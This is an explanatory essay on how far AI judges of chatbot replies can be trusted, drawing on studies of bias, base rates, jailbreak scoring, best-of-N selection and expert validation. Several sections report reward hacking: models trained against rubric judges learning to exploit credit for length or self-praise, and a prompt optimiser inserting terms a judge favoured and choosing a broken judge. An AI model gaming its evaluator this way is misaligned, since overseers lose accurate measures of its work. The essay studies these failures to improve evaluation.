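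Developers can try to remove the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out what the person might have missed. They also suggest looking for the few labels that most affect how the system behaves on confusing cases, then checking or discarding them. They say that if a reporter needs 10,000 examples, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. The hurried annotator's rate is 1 in 100. Even removing every mistake would move the developer from Theorem 5.1, where a simulator is certain, to Theorem 5.2, where it is only possible.

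Mistakes can also pass from one judge to another. If a developer trains a cheaper judge on Judge B's verdicts, Judge B's mistakes are learnable too, so a capable new judge would reproduce the annotator's oversights without seeing the annotator's labels.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the system's answer does not influence the evaluator, so it does not apply when annotators see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish honesty (reporting one's best guess) from truthfulness (being right). The two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information. A medical judge without current prescribing information could always report its best guess and still approve dangerous replies, so a wrong verdict alone does not show that a judge is simulating anyone.

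Many developers build a judge by writing instructions for a general language model, and use labels only to check it. The theorems do not apply directly here, but the likelihood ratios do, because a label that both kinds of judge would match cannot distinguish them, whether the developer uses it for training or for checking.

Some developers also put a few labelled examples in the judge's instructions, and these can distort its verdicts in a cruder way. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers under evaluation fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples. When most examples were labelled "yes", the judge accepted far more answers than people did. This raised measured accuracy on NExT-QA, a test of questions about videos, by 26.8 points without improving the judge's agreement with people. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect.

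### Does training favour one kind of judge?

Friedl and colleagues write in their abstract that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest system with certainty. The theorem itself also assumes indifference, and the result depends mostly on that assumption. They call a training method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either, so the assumption is partly about the developers' ignorance. If training may produce any system with a perfect score, and a simulator has a perfect score, then training may produce a simulator. The theorem does not give a probability that training will go wrong.

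Training tends to find some of the systems that fit the same data more readily than others, and it may favor the intended one. Christiano and colleagues offer two reasons why it might. A direct translator might be simpler, because it only has to locate a few human concepts in the prediction model, while a simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. It might also be faster, because it reuses results that the prediction model has already computed.

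They then describe cases where each advantage disappears. A model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but translation can become harder as the prediction model grows and becomes less like human thought. If the model represents a room as atoms, for example, even counting the people in it requires a long translation. At some point, simulating a person becomes simpler than translating. The argument from speed fails if imitating human reasoning about the training examples takes little computation. They consider this second counterexample weaker, since a cleverly chosen set of hard examples might make imitation too slow.

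Both kinds of judge may be easy for a language model to learn. Christiano and colleagues note that a system that predicts the world already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a judge that simulates the annotator could reuse. Language models are trained on a lot of text in which people praise, criticise and overlook things. But they are also trained on pharmacology textbooks, so a model can produce the fact that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin as easily as it can predict what the annotator would say. The intended verdict is probably harder to learn on subjects that few people have written about correctly.

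The contest asked for training methods that would escape the known counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it found a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals. Several of the counterexamples, including some to proposals that did not win, apply to judges:

- **Look for a model of people inside the system.** A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so training could penalise any system whose internal calculations help another model to predict people. But a simulator could have its calculations scrambled so that nothing else can use them. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, even the scrambled version would be simpler and faster.
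- **Reward sensitivity.** A direct translator answers differently in two situations that look the same on camera, while a simulator answers identically. Training could therefore reward answers that vary. But a simulator could use the prediction model's internal state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers among those a person would find plausible.
- **Start with weak systems.** Translation may be the easiest method for a simple system, and small updates might preserve it as the system grows. But a growing system can develop an entirely new way of predicting the world, and adding a simulator for the new part may be easier than adding a translator. The result would be a mixture of the two.
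- **Train several systems and require them to agree.** If training favours simulators, most of the systems will be simulators, and they will agree with one another.

The scrambled simulator makes it hard to recognise Judge B by inspecting its internals. Because of the mixture, it is also risky to test a judge on drug interactions and then rely on it for everything else.

These counterexamples are all hypothetical. Most assume that simulation is simpler and faster than translation, and the Alignment Research Center says that some need further pessimistic assumptions. They show that the proposed methods aren't guaranteed to work, but the methods might still work in practice. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case. To find out how real models behave, researchers have begun training them on easy questions and testing them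 on hard ones.

### What behaviour can still rule out

Behaviour can narrow the possibilities even when it cannot reduce them to one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out by how much in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an AI system chooses the action it expects to have the best result, and that it has learned the true effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it.

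The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose effects depend on blood pressure. In the observed environment, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level. Treatment 1 always works for these patients, and treatment 2 works for half of them. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. An observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

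For the 40% of patients already at that level, treatment 1 is better by 50 percentage points, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its average advantage. Nobody has observed how the treatments work at that level for the other 60%. The AI might expect treatment 1 to succeed for all of them and treatment 2 for none, or the reverse, so they could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

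If 80% of the observed patients had been at that level, with the same success rates, the advantage would lie between +0.2 and +0.6, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 2. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 2 once the share exceeds two thirds. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the general condition, and Theorem 2 shows that observing the AI in several environments tightens the limits. Theorem 3 shows that if the AI learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

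Similar arithmetic applies to a judge's accuracy. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are of familiar kinds, which the judge gets right 95% of the time, and the developer doesn't know how often it is right about the other 10%. The judge's overall accuracy lies between 85.5% and 95.5%. More labels for the familiar kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but leave the range just as wide. Checking the judge's verdicts on the unfamiliar replies against a reliable source would narrow it.

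These limits hold only if the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve, which is in doubt for Judges A and B. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the medical AI pursues its own notion of health. When a patient is measured as healthy, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower limit on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about the match, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, so the AI's behaviour provides no information. A developer would likewise need independent evidence of how closely the judge's target follows patient safety, and labels that both kinds of judge would match can't provide it.

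### When is a preference a bias?

The same ambiguity affects attempts to correct a judge's biases. Suppose a judge usually prefers longer answers. It might overrate length, or the longer answers might be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of the judge's own comparisons can separate these explanations.

Their model gives each answer an apparent quality, which is its true quality plus a bonus for length. Suppose a long answer has an apparent quality of 3 and a short one has 2. The long answer could be 1 point better with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of 1, or 1 point worse with a bonus of 2. All three explanations predict the same verdicts in every comparison. In general, adding any amount to the true quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the bonus leaves the predictions unchanged. Xu and colleagues checked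 this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every size of bonus fitted the verdicts equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

A statistical correction for length must assume something about how length relates to quality, usually that they are unrelated. Results on three public test sets show that the correction helps when this assumption is roughly true and does harm when it is false.

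| Test set | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs | Agreement with human verdicts | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, "Manual" pairs | Agreement with human verdicts | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | Agreement with human verdicts | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | Share of the best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | Share of the top two answers found | 58% | 52% |

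In LLMBar's "Neighbor" and "Manual" pairs, the worse answer is superficially attractive by design. In the "Neighbor" pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people chose it 13% of the time. On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher ratings, so correcting for length removed part of what they valued. The Nectar result is harder to interpret because its reference rankings come from GPT-4, which may overrate detail too. The LLMBar corrections also had an advantage, because their size was fitted to human verdicts.

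Researchers face a similar problem in testing whether judges favour their own writing. A judge might prefer its own answers because they are its own, because it likes their style or because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections in a task with no correct answer, instead of ordinary written answers. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, they no longer preferred their own. When selections were matched for quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

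Xu and colleagues use a similar method to separate length from quality. They write the same content in a terse and an elaborate version and treat the two as equal in quality, so any preference between them measures how much the judge favors elaboration. With 40 pieces of content written both ways, the comparisons gave strong evidence about the size of the bonus for elaboration, while the same number of unpaired answers gave none.

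A developer who can't rewrite the answers can use a small set of trusted verdicts, applying the correction only if the corrected judge agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6% of sets. When the correction would have helped, the rule applied it only 59% of the time, even with 40 trusted verdicts.

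Both methods require someone to decide what counts as quality. Xu and colleagues could treat their terse and elaborate versions as equal because the added clauses had no content. But a medical chatbot's longer reply might explain why ibuprofen is dangerous or reassure a frightened patient, so a judge that prefers it may be responding to better care.

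## Does agreement survive new material and outputs selected to score well?

Trusted verdicts can show that a judge works on the replies in a validation set, but the replies it scores in use may differ. Bad replies may be much rarer, the chatbot may get new kinds of question, or a new version may write in a different style. The developer may also select replies that the judge scores highly, or train the chatbot to produce them, which favours any reply the judge overrates.

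### When bad replies are rare

Developers often validate a judge on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, so that there are enough bad ones to measure how often the judge passes them. Suppose a judge passes 10% of bad outputs (its false-pass rate) and rejects 5% of good ones (its false-alarm rate). Its accuracy on a balanced set is then 92.5%, the average of 90% on bad outputs and 95% on good ones.

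A decent chatbot gives few dangerous replies in use. If 1% of 10,000 replies are dangerous, the judge flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are right. The judge's error rates are the same as before and its accuracy has risen to 95%, but its kappa has fallen from 0.85 to 0.25.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. A pharmacist who reviews the flags will spend most of the time on good replies. Only 10 of the 9,415 passed replies are bad, so someone who relies on the passes is better off than before. The judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right.

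Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe the same problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. MagicSchool has 21 AI judges that each look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the product. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs. A second AI judge re-examined the flagged outputs and confirmed only 6% of the failures.

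MagicSchool began running most of the judges several times on each output and raising a flag only if the output failed every run. It chose the best model for each judge separately, and rewrote most of the instructions so that a judge would fail an output only for a clear and serious fault. On 2,482 test cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were right (0.6%). The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were right (49%).

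Requiring several runs to agree would work even better if the runs made independent mistakes. With three independent runs, the judge in the earlier example would wrongly flag about one of the 9,900 good replies and still catch 73 of the 100 bad ones. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's answers with an imperfect checker, points out that repeated calls on the same answer are not independent. A judge that misunderstands a reply once will probably misunderstand it again.

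The improvement at MagicSchool is hard to measure exactly. The company wrote the test cases instead of taking them from live traffic, and it tuned the judges on those same cases. Reviewers checked all the new flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the old ones. The new instructions also define failure more narrowly, so some outputs now pass because the standard changed.

To check that the new judges still caught severe failures, the company wrote 570 outputs with unmistakable faults, and the judges caught them all. For the judge with the fewest of these cases (12), a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The test also doesn't cover moderate or borderline faults. A failure such as a polite, plausible reply about ibuprofen might get past at least one of several runs, and under the new rule an output passes if any run passes it. Rohlfs and colleagues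 say the rule would be wrong for a system that blocks harmful content as it appears.

The judge can also change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product's outputs had not become less accurate.

### New models, subjects and attacks

The calculations above use fixed error rates, but a judge's error rates can change under distribution shift, when the material it evaluates in use differs from the material the developer validated it on.

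Judge B shows how this can happen without any loss of agreement. It missed 10 of the 100 harmful replies in the validation set. Suppose all ten involved drug interactions, and the chatbot is then used in a clinic for elderly patients, where interactions account for half of the harmful replies. Judge B now misses half of the harmful replies, but it still agrees perfectly with the hurried annotator, who misses the same ones.

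*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied tests in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful content and an AI judge counts the successes. It varied the attack method, the model under attack and the subject of the request. An attack can distort the model's text, and different models refuse or comply in different styles. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence.

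People scored 6,642 outputs from 1 to 5, and the study counted scores of 3 or above as harmful. It compared four judges with these labels on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. The judges did little better than guessing, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on combinations of the three factors. Without any special attack, one judge's accuracy was as low as 45% on outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and as high as 58% on outputs from a larger Google model.

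Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. The study estimated that a judge called JailJudge would score a harmful output from Llama above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance. Agreement among the four judges did not guarantee correct verdicts either, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

These figures describe only hard cases. The researchers labelled only outputs that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. If a test produced 10,000 outputs and 9,000 were obvious refusals, a judge that recognised every refusal and guessed on the rest would be right 95% of the time. It would be right only half the time on the other 1,000, which are the kind of output this study labelled. The same judge could therefore show high agreement with humans in earlier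 validation and near-chance accuracy here.

The four judges were also older models specialised for safety, including one built on Llama 2, so leading general-purpose models might do better. People labelled an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition of harm would lose accuracy even if it understood every output correctly.

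The paper reports that 1,437 of the outputs flagged by the first judge were labelled harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 22% were harmful. It gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but appears to have swapped them.

Many false alarms from the judge can greatly inflate an attack's reported success. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs for a request, so every attempt is another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, an attack that made many attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

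The study also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges are more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. Results on that set should be easier to trust, but the set leaves out the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

### Picking replies that pass

A developer who selects or trains outputs to score well puts the judge under optimisation pressure, because the process favours bad outputs that the judge wrongly passes along with good ones. Similarly, an attacker who searches for outputs that the judge rates as harmful will find its false alarms.

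Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of bad replies, and a chatbot writes 100 bad replies to a question it can't answer. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it rejects all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. With 500 bad replies, that chance rises above 99%.

Usually some of the candidates are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* works out the chance of success for a system that picks at random among the candidates its checker accepts:

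chance of success = chance that at least one candidate passes × share of passing candidates that are good

The table applies this formula to 100 candidates and a judge that accepts 95% of good replies and 1% of bad ones.

| Share of candidates that are good | At least one passes | Passing replies that are good | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 91% | 91% |
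| 1% | 86% | 49% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 9% | 6% |
| none | 63% | 0% | 0% |

Writing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't raise the share of passing replies that are good. If 1% of candidates are good, the chance of success can't exceed 49%, however many the chatbot writes. The same judge is therefore reliable on easy questions but not on hard ones.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution, and asked human experts to review the accepted solutions. Of these, 28% were wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. The paper does not show that the checker was an AI judge, but two language models also reviewed the accepted solutions and found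 errors in only 24% and 13% of those in the hardest group.

Some judges also accept replies that contain no answer at all, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

A developer can take the highest-scoring reply rather than any reply that passes. The judge must then rank replies to the same question, and it can do this poorly even when its scores correlate with human ratings overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score four replies to each of 5,000 questions on a scale of 0 to 100. Across all the replies, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But choosing the top-scoring reply to each question gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

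Most of the agreement came from differences between questions. A judge of medical replies might correctly give high scores to all four replies about washing hands and low scores to all four about warfarin. That would raise the correlation without showing which warfarin reply is safest. In Landesberg's data, the correlation among replies to the same question was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave the same score to both replies in 67% of pairs.

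On 7,000 pairs of replies, asking the judge to compare the two directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement, while scoring each reply separately achieved 21%. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raised both figures, and the advantage did not always hold when the judge chose among four replies.

Choosing from more answers is harder in any case. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, found that they were less accurate at picking a verified answer from among four to seven flawed ones than from a pair with one flawed answer. Some of this drop occurs because each added answer gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wins each comparison 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the right answer above five wrong ones only 59% of the time. Accuracy measured on pairs therefore overstates how well a judge will choose from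 a larger group.

### Training against a judge

According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI researchers have studied this mostly with reward models, which score a chatbot's outputs during training and are usually trained on people's comparisons of outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised outputs to score well with the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

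When Gao and colleagues generated n outputs and kept the one with the highest score, the change in the gold score followed a simple curve:

change in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model would normally write. It grows slowly, from about 1.9 for the best of 100 outputs to 2.9 for the best of 10,000. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement fades. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues found this curve using up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

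Random mistakes alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent random error, both with normal distributions. Selecting for a high score then improves true quality by a fixed share of the apparent improvement:

share that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent improvement is real. The outputs improve less than their scores do, but more selection never makes them worse. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the fall in quality they saw needs another explanation, such as errors that follow a different pattern. For example, a judge that gives detailed replies higher scores might be right about most ordinary replies but wrong about the extremely long ones that training produces.

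More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the improvement that a reward model can support. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K measures how far optimisation has moved the outputs. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. If the improvement is proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

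They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the best results closely. A formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. In both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues, a model supplied the true scores, so the curves might look different if people supplied them.

#### Chatbots trained on AI verdicts

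When an AI judge supplies the reward in training, it often checks each reply against a list of criteria for the question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and science questions. They compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

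The weaker of their two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, the same as the median agreement rate with experts in the medical studies described earlier. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. At each check, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

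A typical mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part. For example, a reply might get credit for warning against ibuprofen and offering a safer painkiller when it only gave the warning. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

A stronger training judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria before training. In medicine, between 15% and 21% of the criteria it newly credited were credited wrongly, and this share did not rise over time. The model being trained also kept improving on HealthBench, so a better judge made training much safer.

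But even correct verdicts on the criteria did not guarantee better replies. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge over the original model on 86% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little of it penalised errors. During training, replies became longer and contained more false claims. The criteria, as well as the judge, had failed to capture good medical advice.

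The panel members could share mistakes with the training judges, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, argues that a fixed bias can't explain why one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, because it would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount. This is true if the judge is equally generous to every reply. But if the training judge always gives extra credit for length, its scores will rise as the chatbot learns to write longer replies, and if the stronger judge unfairly penalises length, its scores will fall. Diverging scores therefore show that the judges increasingly disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

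Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this uncertainty by adding a known bias to an AI judge's score. A reply received a bonus whenever it had a particular feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight training runs, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. In the other two, the model did not learn to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

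Training on health questions with the ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. The model began to exploit a bonus after 68 to 478 training steps, and tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature was more common in good replies.

A validation set can easily miss a judge's bias toward replies that contain self-praise. If only one reply in 1,000 contains it, a judge that wrongly passes all such replies loses at most 0.1 percentage points of agreement with humans. Once training has made self-praise common to most replies, the same bias affects most of the judge's verdicts.

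### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A developer can apply optimisation pressure without training a model, by having one model rewrite another's instructions, running each version on test cases and keeping any that scores better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports running such a system for several months on contracts, legal compliance and code.

In one compliance task, an AI judge checked whether a system's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. An optimiser found that the judge favoured certain terms and instructed the system to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

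This is a clear example but weak evidence of how often this happens. Wahi's compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, and he ran each measurement once. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 of 13. No whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases.

Tuning a judge to agree with people can go wrong in the same way. Wahi's team adjusted a judge of code quality until it gave the same rating as human engineers on 80% of 15 code directories. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9% of the reference ratings on the full set of 54. That is 12 matches among the 15 and 16 (41%) among the other 39. But people had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them had rated the rest. If those are the same 15 used to adjust the judge, the drop reflects the change from human to model ratings as well as unfamiliar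 code.

In an early version of the code-quality system, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The typical error against the reference ratings was 0.96 points for the judge's real scores and 0.92 for the constant 3s. The system therefore chose the broken judge as the best version, and the mistake was found only when a person checked.

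## What can an independent panel of experts establish?

Wahi's judge of code quality did well on the 15 directories his team used to tune it and much worse on the rest. A developer can catch such a failure by having experts grade material that wasn't used to build the judge. For the medical chatbot, the panel might be three pharmacists with half an hour per reply and a table of drug interactions. They would fail the ibuprofen reply, so comparing the judges' verdicts with theirs would favour Judge A over Judge B.

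### What to hold out

Testing a judge on new replies rules out a good score that comes only from tuning, as with Wahi's judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the human-labelled items at random and tuning the judge only on data that does not overlap with them. Overlap is easy to miss. *Our Own Jev* (2026), which describes a judge built in-house, found that 56 of its 200 held-out sessions overlapped with its training records. The trained judges' accuracy was 1.5 to 3.8 points lower on the other 144 sessions than on all 200. Memory may not explain the drop, because an untrained model that had never seen the 56 sessions was also more accurate on them.

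Checking the judge against new experts rules out a different shortcut, copying one expert's habits. A judge trained on one pharmacist's verdicts may have learned to fail any reply that doesn't mention a doctor, because that pharmacist does. It would still agree with that pharmacist on new replies, but not with other pharmacists. The raters should also have no stake in the result. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used five raters who were not independent of its author, and concedes that such a panel cannot corroborate its main claim.

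The panel also needs cases from subjects that the developer did not use in building the judge, since a good result on drug interactions may not carry over to psychotherapy. A good result in one language may not carry over to another either. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study that used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them. Another study in the same review found that agreement between judges and people was lower in Bengali and Odia.

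Testing a judge on replies from unfamiliar chatbots shows whether it can handle other styles and new kinds of mistake. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) retested its judge on responses from five newer models. When asked whether a description was faithful, the judge labelled all 105 responses faithful. It therefore agreed with the human labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccuracies.

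A model is less likely to have already seen the answers to recent cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used human-rights judgments published from April 2025 onwards because models had memorised well-known older ones. But the training data of the model it studied ran to the end of August 2025, so it could still have included about half of the cases. Recent cases also show whether a medical judge has kept up with changes in advice. The panel's result applies only to the version of the judge it tested, as MagicSchool's experience with an upgraded model shows.

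Many developers have no expert panel to hold out. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the experts who checked the judge in each of 49 studies. The median was three, and 13 studies used none.

### How the experts should work

Each expert should grade the replies alone, before any discussion, without knowing the judge's verdict or which system wrote each reply. A pharmacist who sees that the judge passed a reply may look less carefully for faults, which would raise the pharmacist's agreement with the judge without improving the judge.

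For example, *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests judges of serial drama, used five raters who were not among its authors. They compared pairs of texts in random order without knowing which model had written each one, and could answer that a pair was hard to distinguish. For every pair, they recorded their preference, confidence, main reason and a supporting quotation. The researchers also included 30 pairs in which they had deliberately altered one text, to check that the raters were paying attention.

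Experts' written reasons show whether their agreement is accidental. Two pharmacists might both fail the ibuprofen reply, one because of the risk of bleeding and the other because the reply sounds too casual. If they disagreed instead, their reasons could show whether one had overlooked something or they held different standards.

The last step is to adjudicate disagreements. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbots' advice, two raters scored each response on several short scales. If they differed by two points or more on any scale, both went back to the requirements for that case, exchanged scores and written justifications, and agreed on a final score, which could be one that neither had given before. They recorded that score with their reasons. They didn't adjudicate smaller differences, but tracked them for patterns. The two raters were the study's authors, so its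 procedure is a better model for an independent panel than its choice of raters. Anyone who copies the procedure should also keep the first scores, because experts' independent agreement can't be measured from scores they settled together.

A random sample may contain too few bad cases to test a judge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to help decide whether citations were real, and its system matched blind human labels 96% of the time. The researchers note that this result could not distinguish the system from a judge that called everything real. They therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations that contained more fabrications, and people labelled them without seeing the system's evidence. When the judge overruled a stricter checker and accepted a citation, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it called a citation fabricated, it was right 48 times out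 of 60. Because the researchers knew how heavily they had sampled each group, they could weight the results to match the original mix.

### How many cases and how many ratings?

A panel's ratings are less informative than their number suggests. The five raters in *DramaGrow* produced 480 records for the first 96 pairs, but these are repeated observations of 96 cases, not 480 independent ones. Cases can also resemble one another. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users' false medical claims, checked its judge on 480 items drawn from only ten medical questions. It allowed for this with a standard formula:

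design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per question (48), and ρ measures how similar the results are for items on the same question. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 5.7, and the 480 items would give as much information as about 84 independent ones.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of agreement. The judge in *The Granularity Gap* had a kappa of 0.78 on 73 responses, but only nine of them were positive cases, and the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00.

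Estimating how well experts agree requires several raters for only some of the cases. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* advises anyone who extends its data with paid online raters to have at least 20% of the cases rated more than once. The shared cases must vary in quality, though. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes a set of counselling sessions in which the experts shared only six. Their scores were within one point of each other 94% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.24. The six sessions were too similar in quality to show whether the experts could tell good sessions from bad ones.

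### The alternative annotator test

Once the experts have finished, the developer has to decide whether the judge is good enough. A fixed threshold such as 80% agreement ignores how often the experts agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each expert in turn. They recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 cases. For three pharmacists, the test works as follows:

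1. Leave out the first pharmacist. For each reply, work out how well the judge matches the other two pharmacists, and how well the first pharmacist matches them.
2. Find the share of replies on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the first pharmacist does. Find the pharmacist's share in the same way. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the pharmacist's share, because people cost more than a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for untrained online workers.
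4. Use a statistical test to see whether the judge's share is reliably higher than the pharmacist's reduced share. If so, the judge wins the comparison.
5. Repeat this for the other two pharmacists, with a correction for the extra chances of a lucky win.
6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the pharmacists.

Suppose the judge does better than the first pharmacist on 9 of 100 replies, worse on 11 and equally well on 80. The judge's share is 89% and the pharmacist's is 91%. The allowance of 0.2 lowers the pharmacist's share to 71%, so the judge wins easily. With an allowance of 0.1, the pharmacist's share would be 81%, and the judge's lead would be too uncertain to count as a win after the correction.

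Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, none of them recent. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Results varied even within a dataset of skin lesion photographs, where every model tested passed on questions about colour but the models did poorly on questions about shape. The researchers therefore advise testing each quality and each subject area separately.

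#### What a pass means

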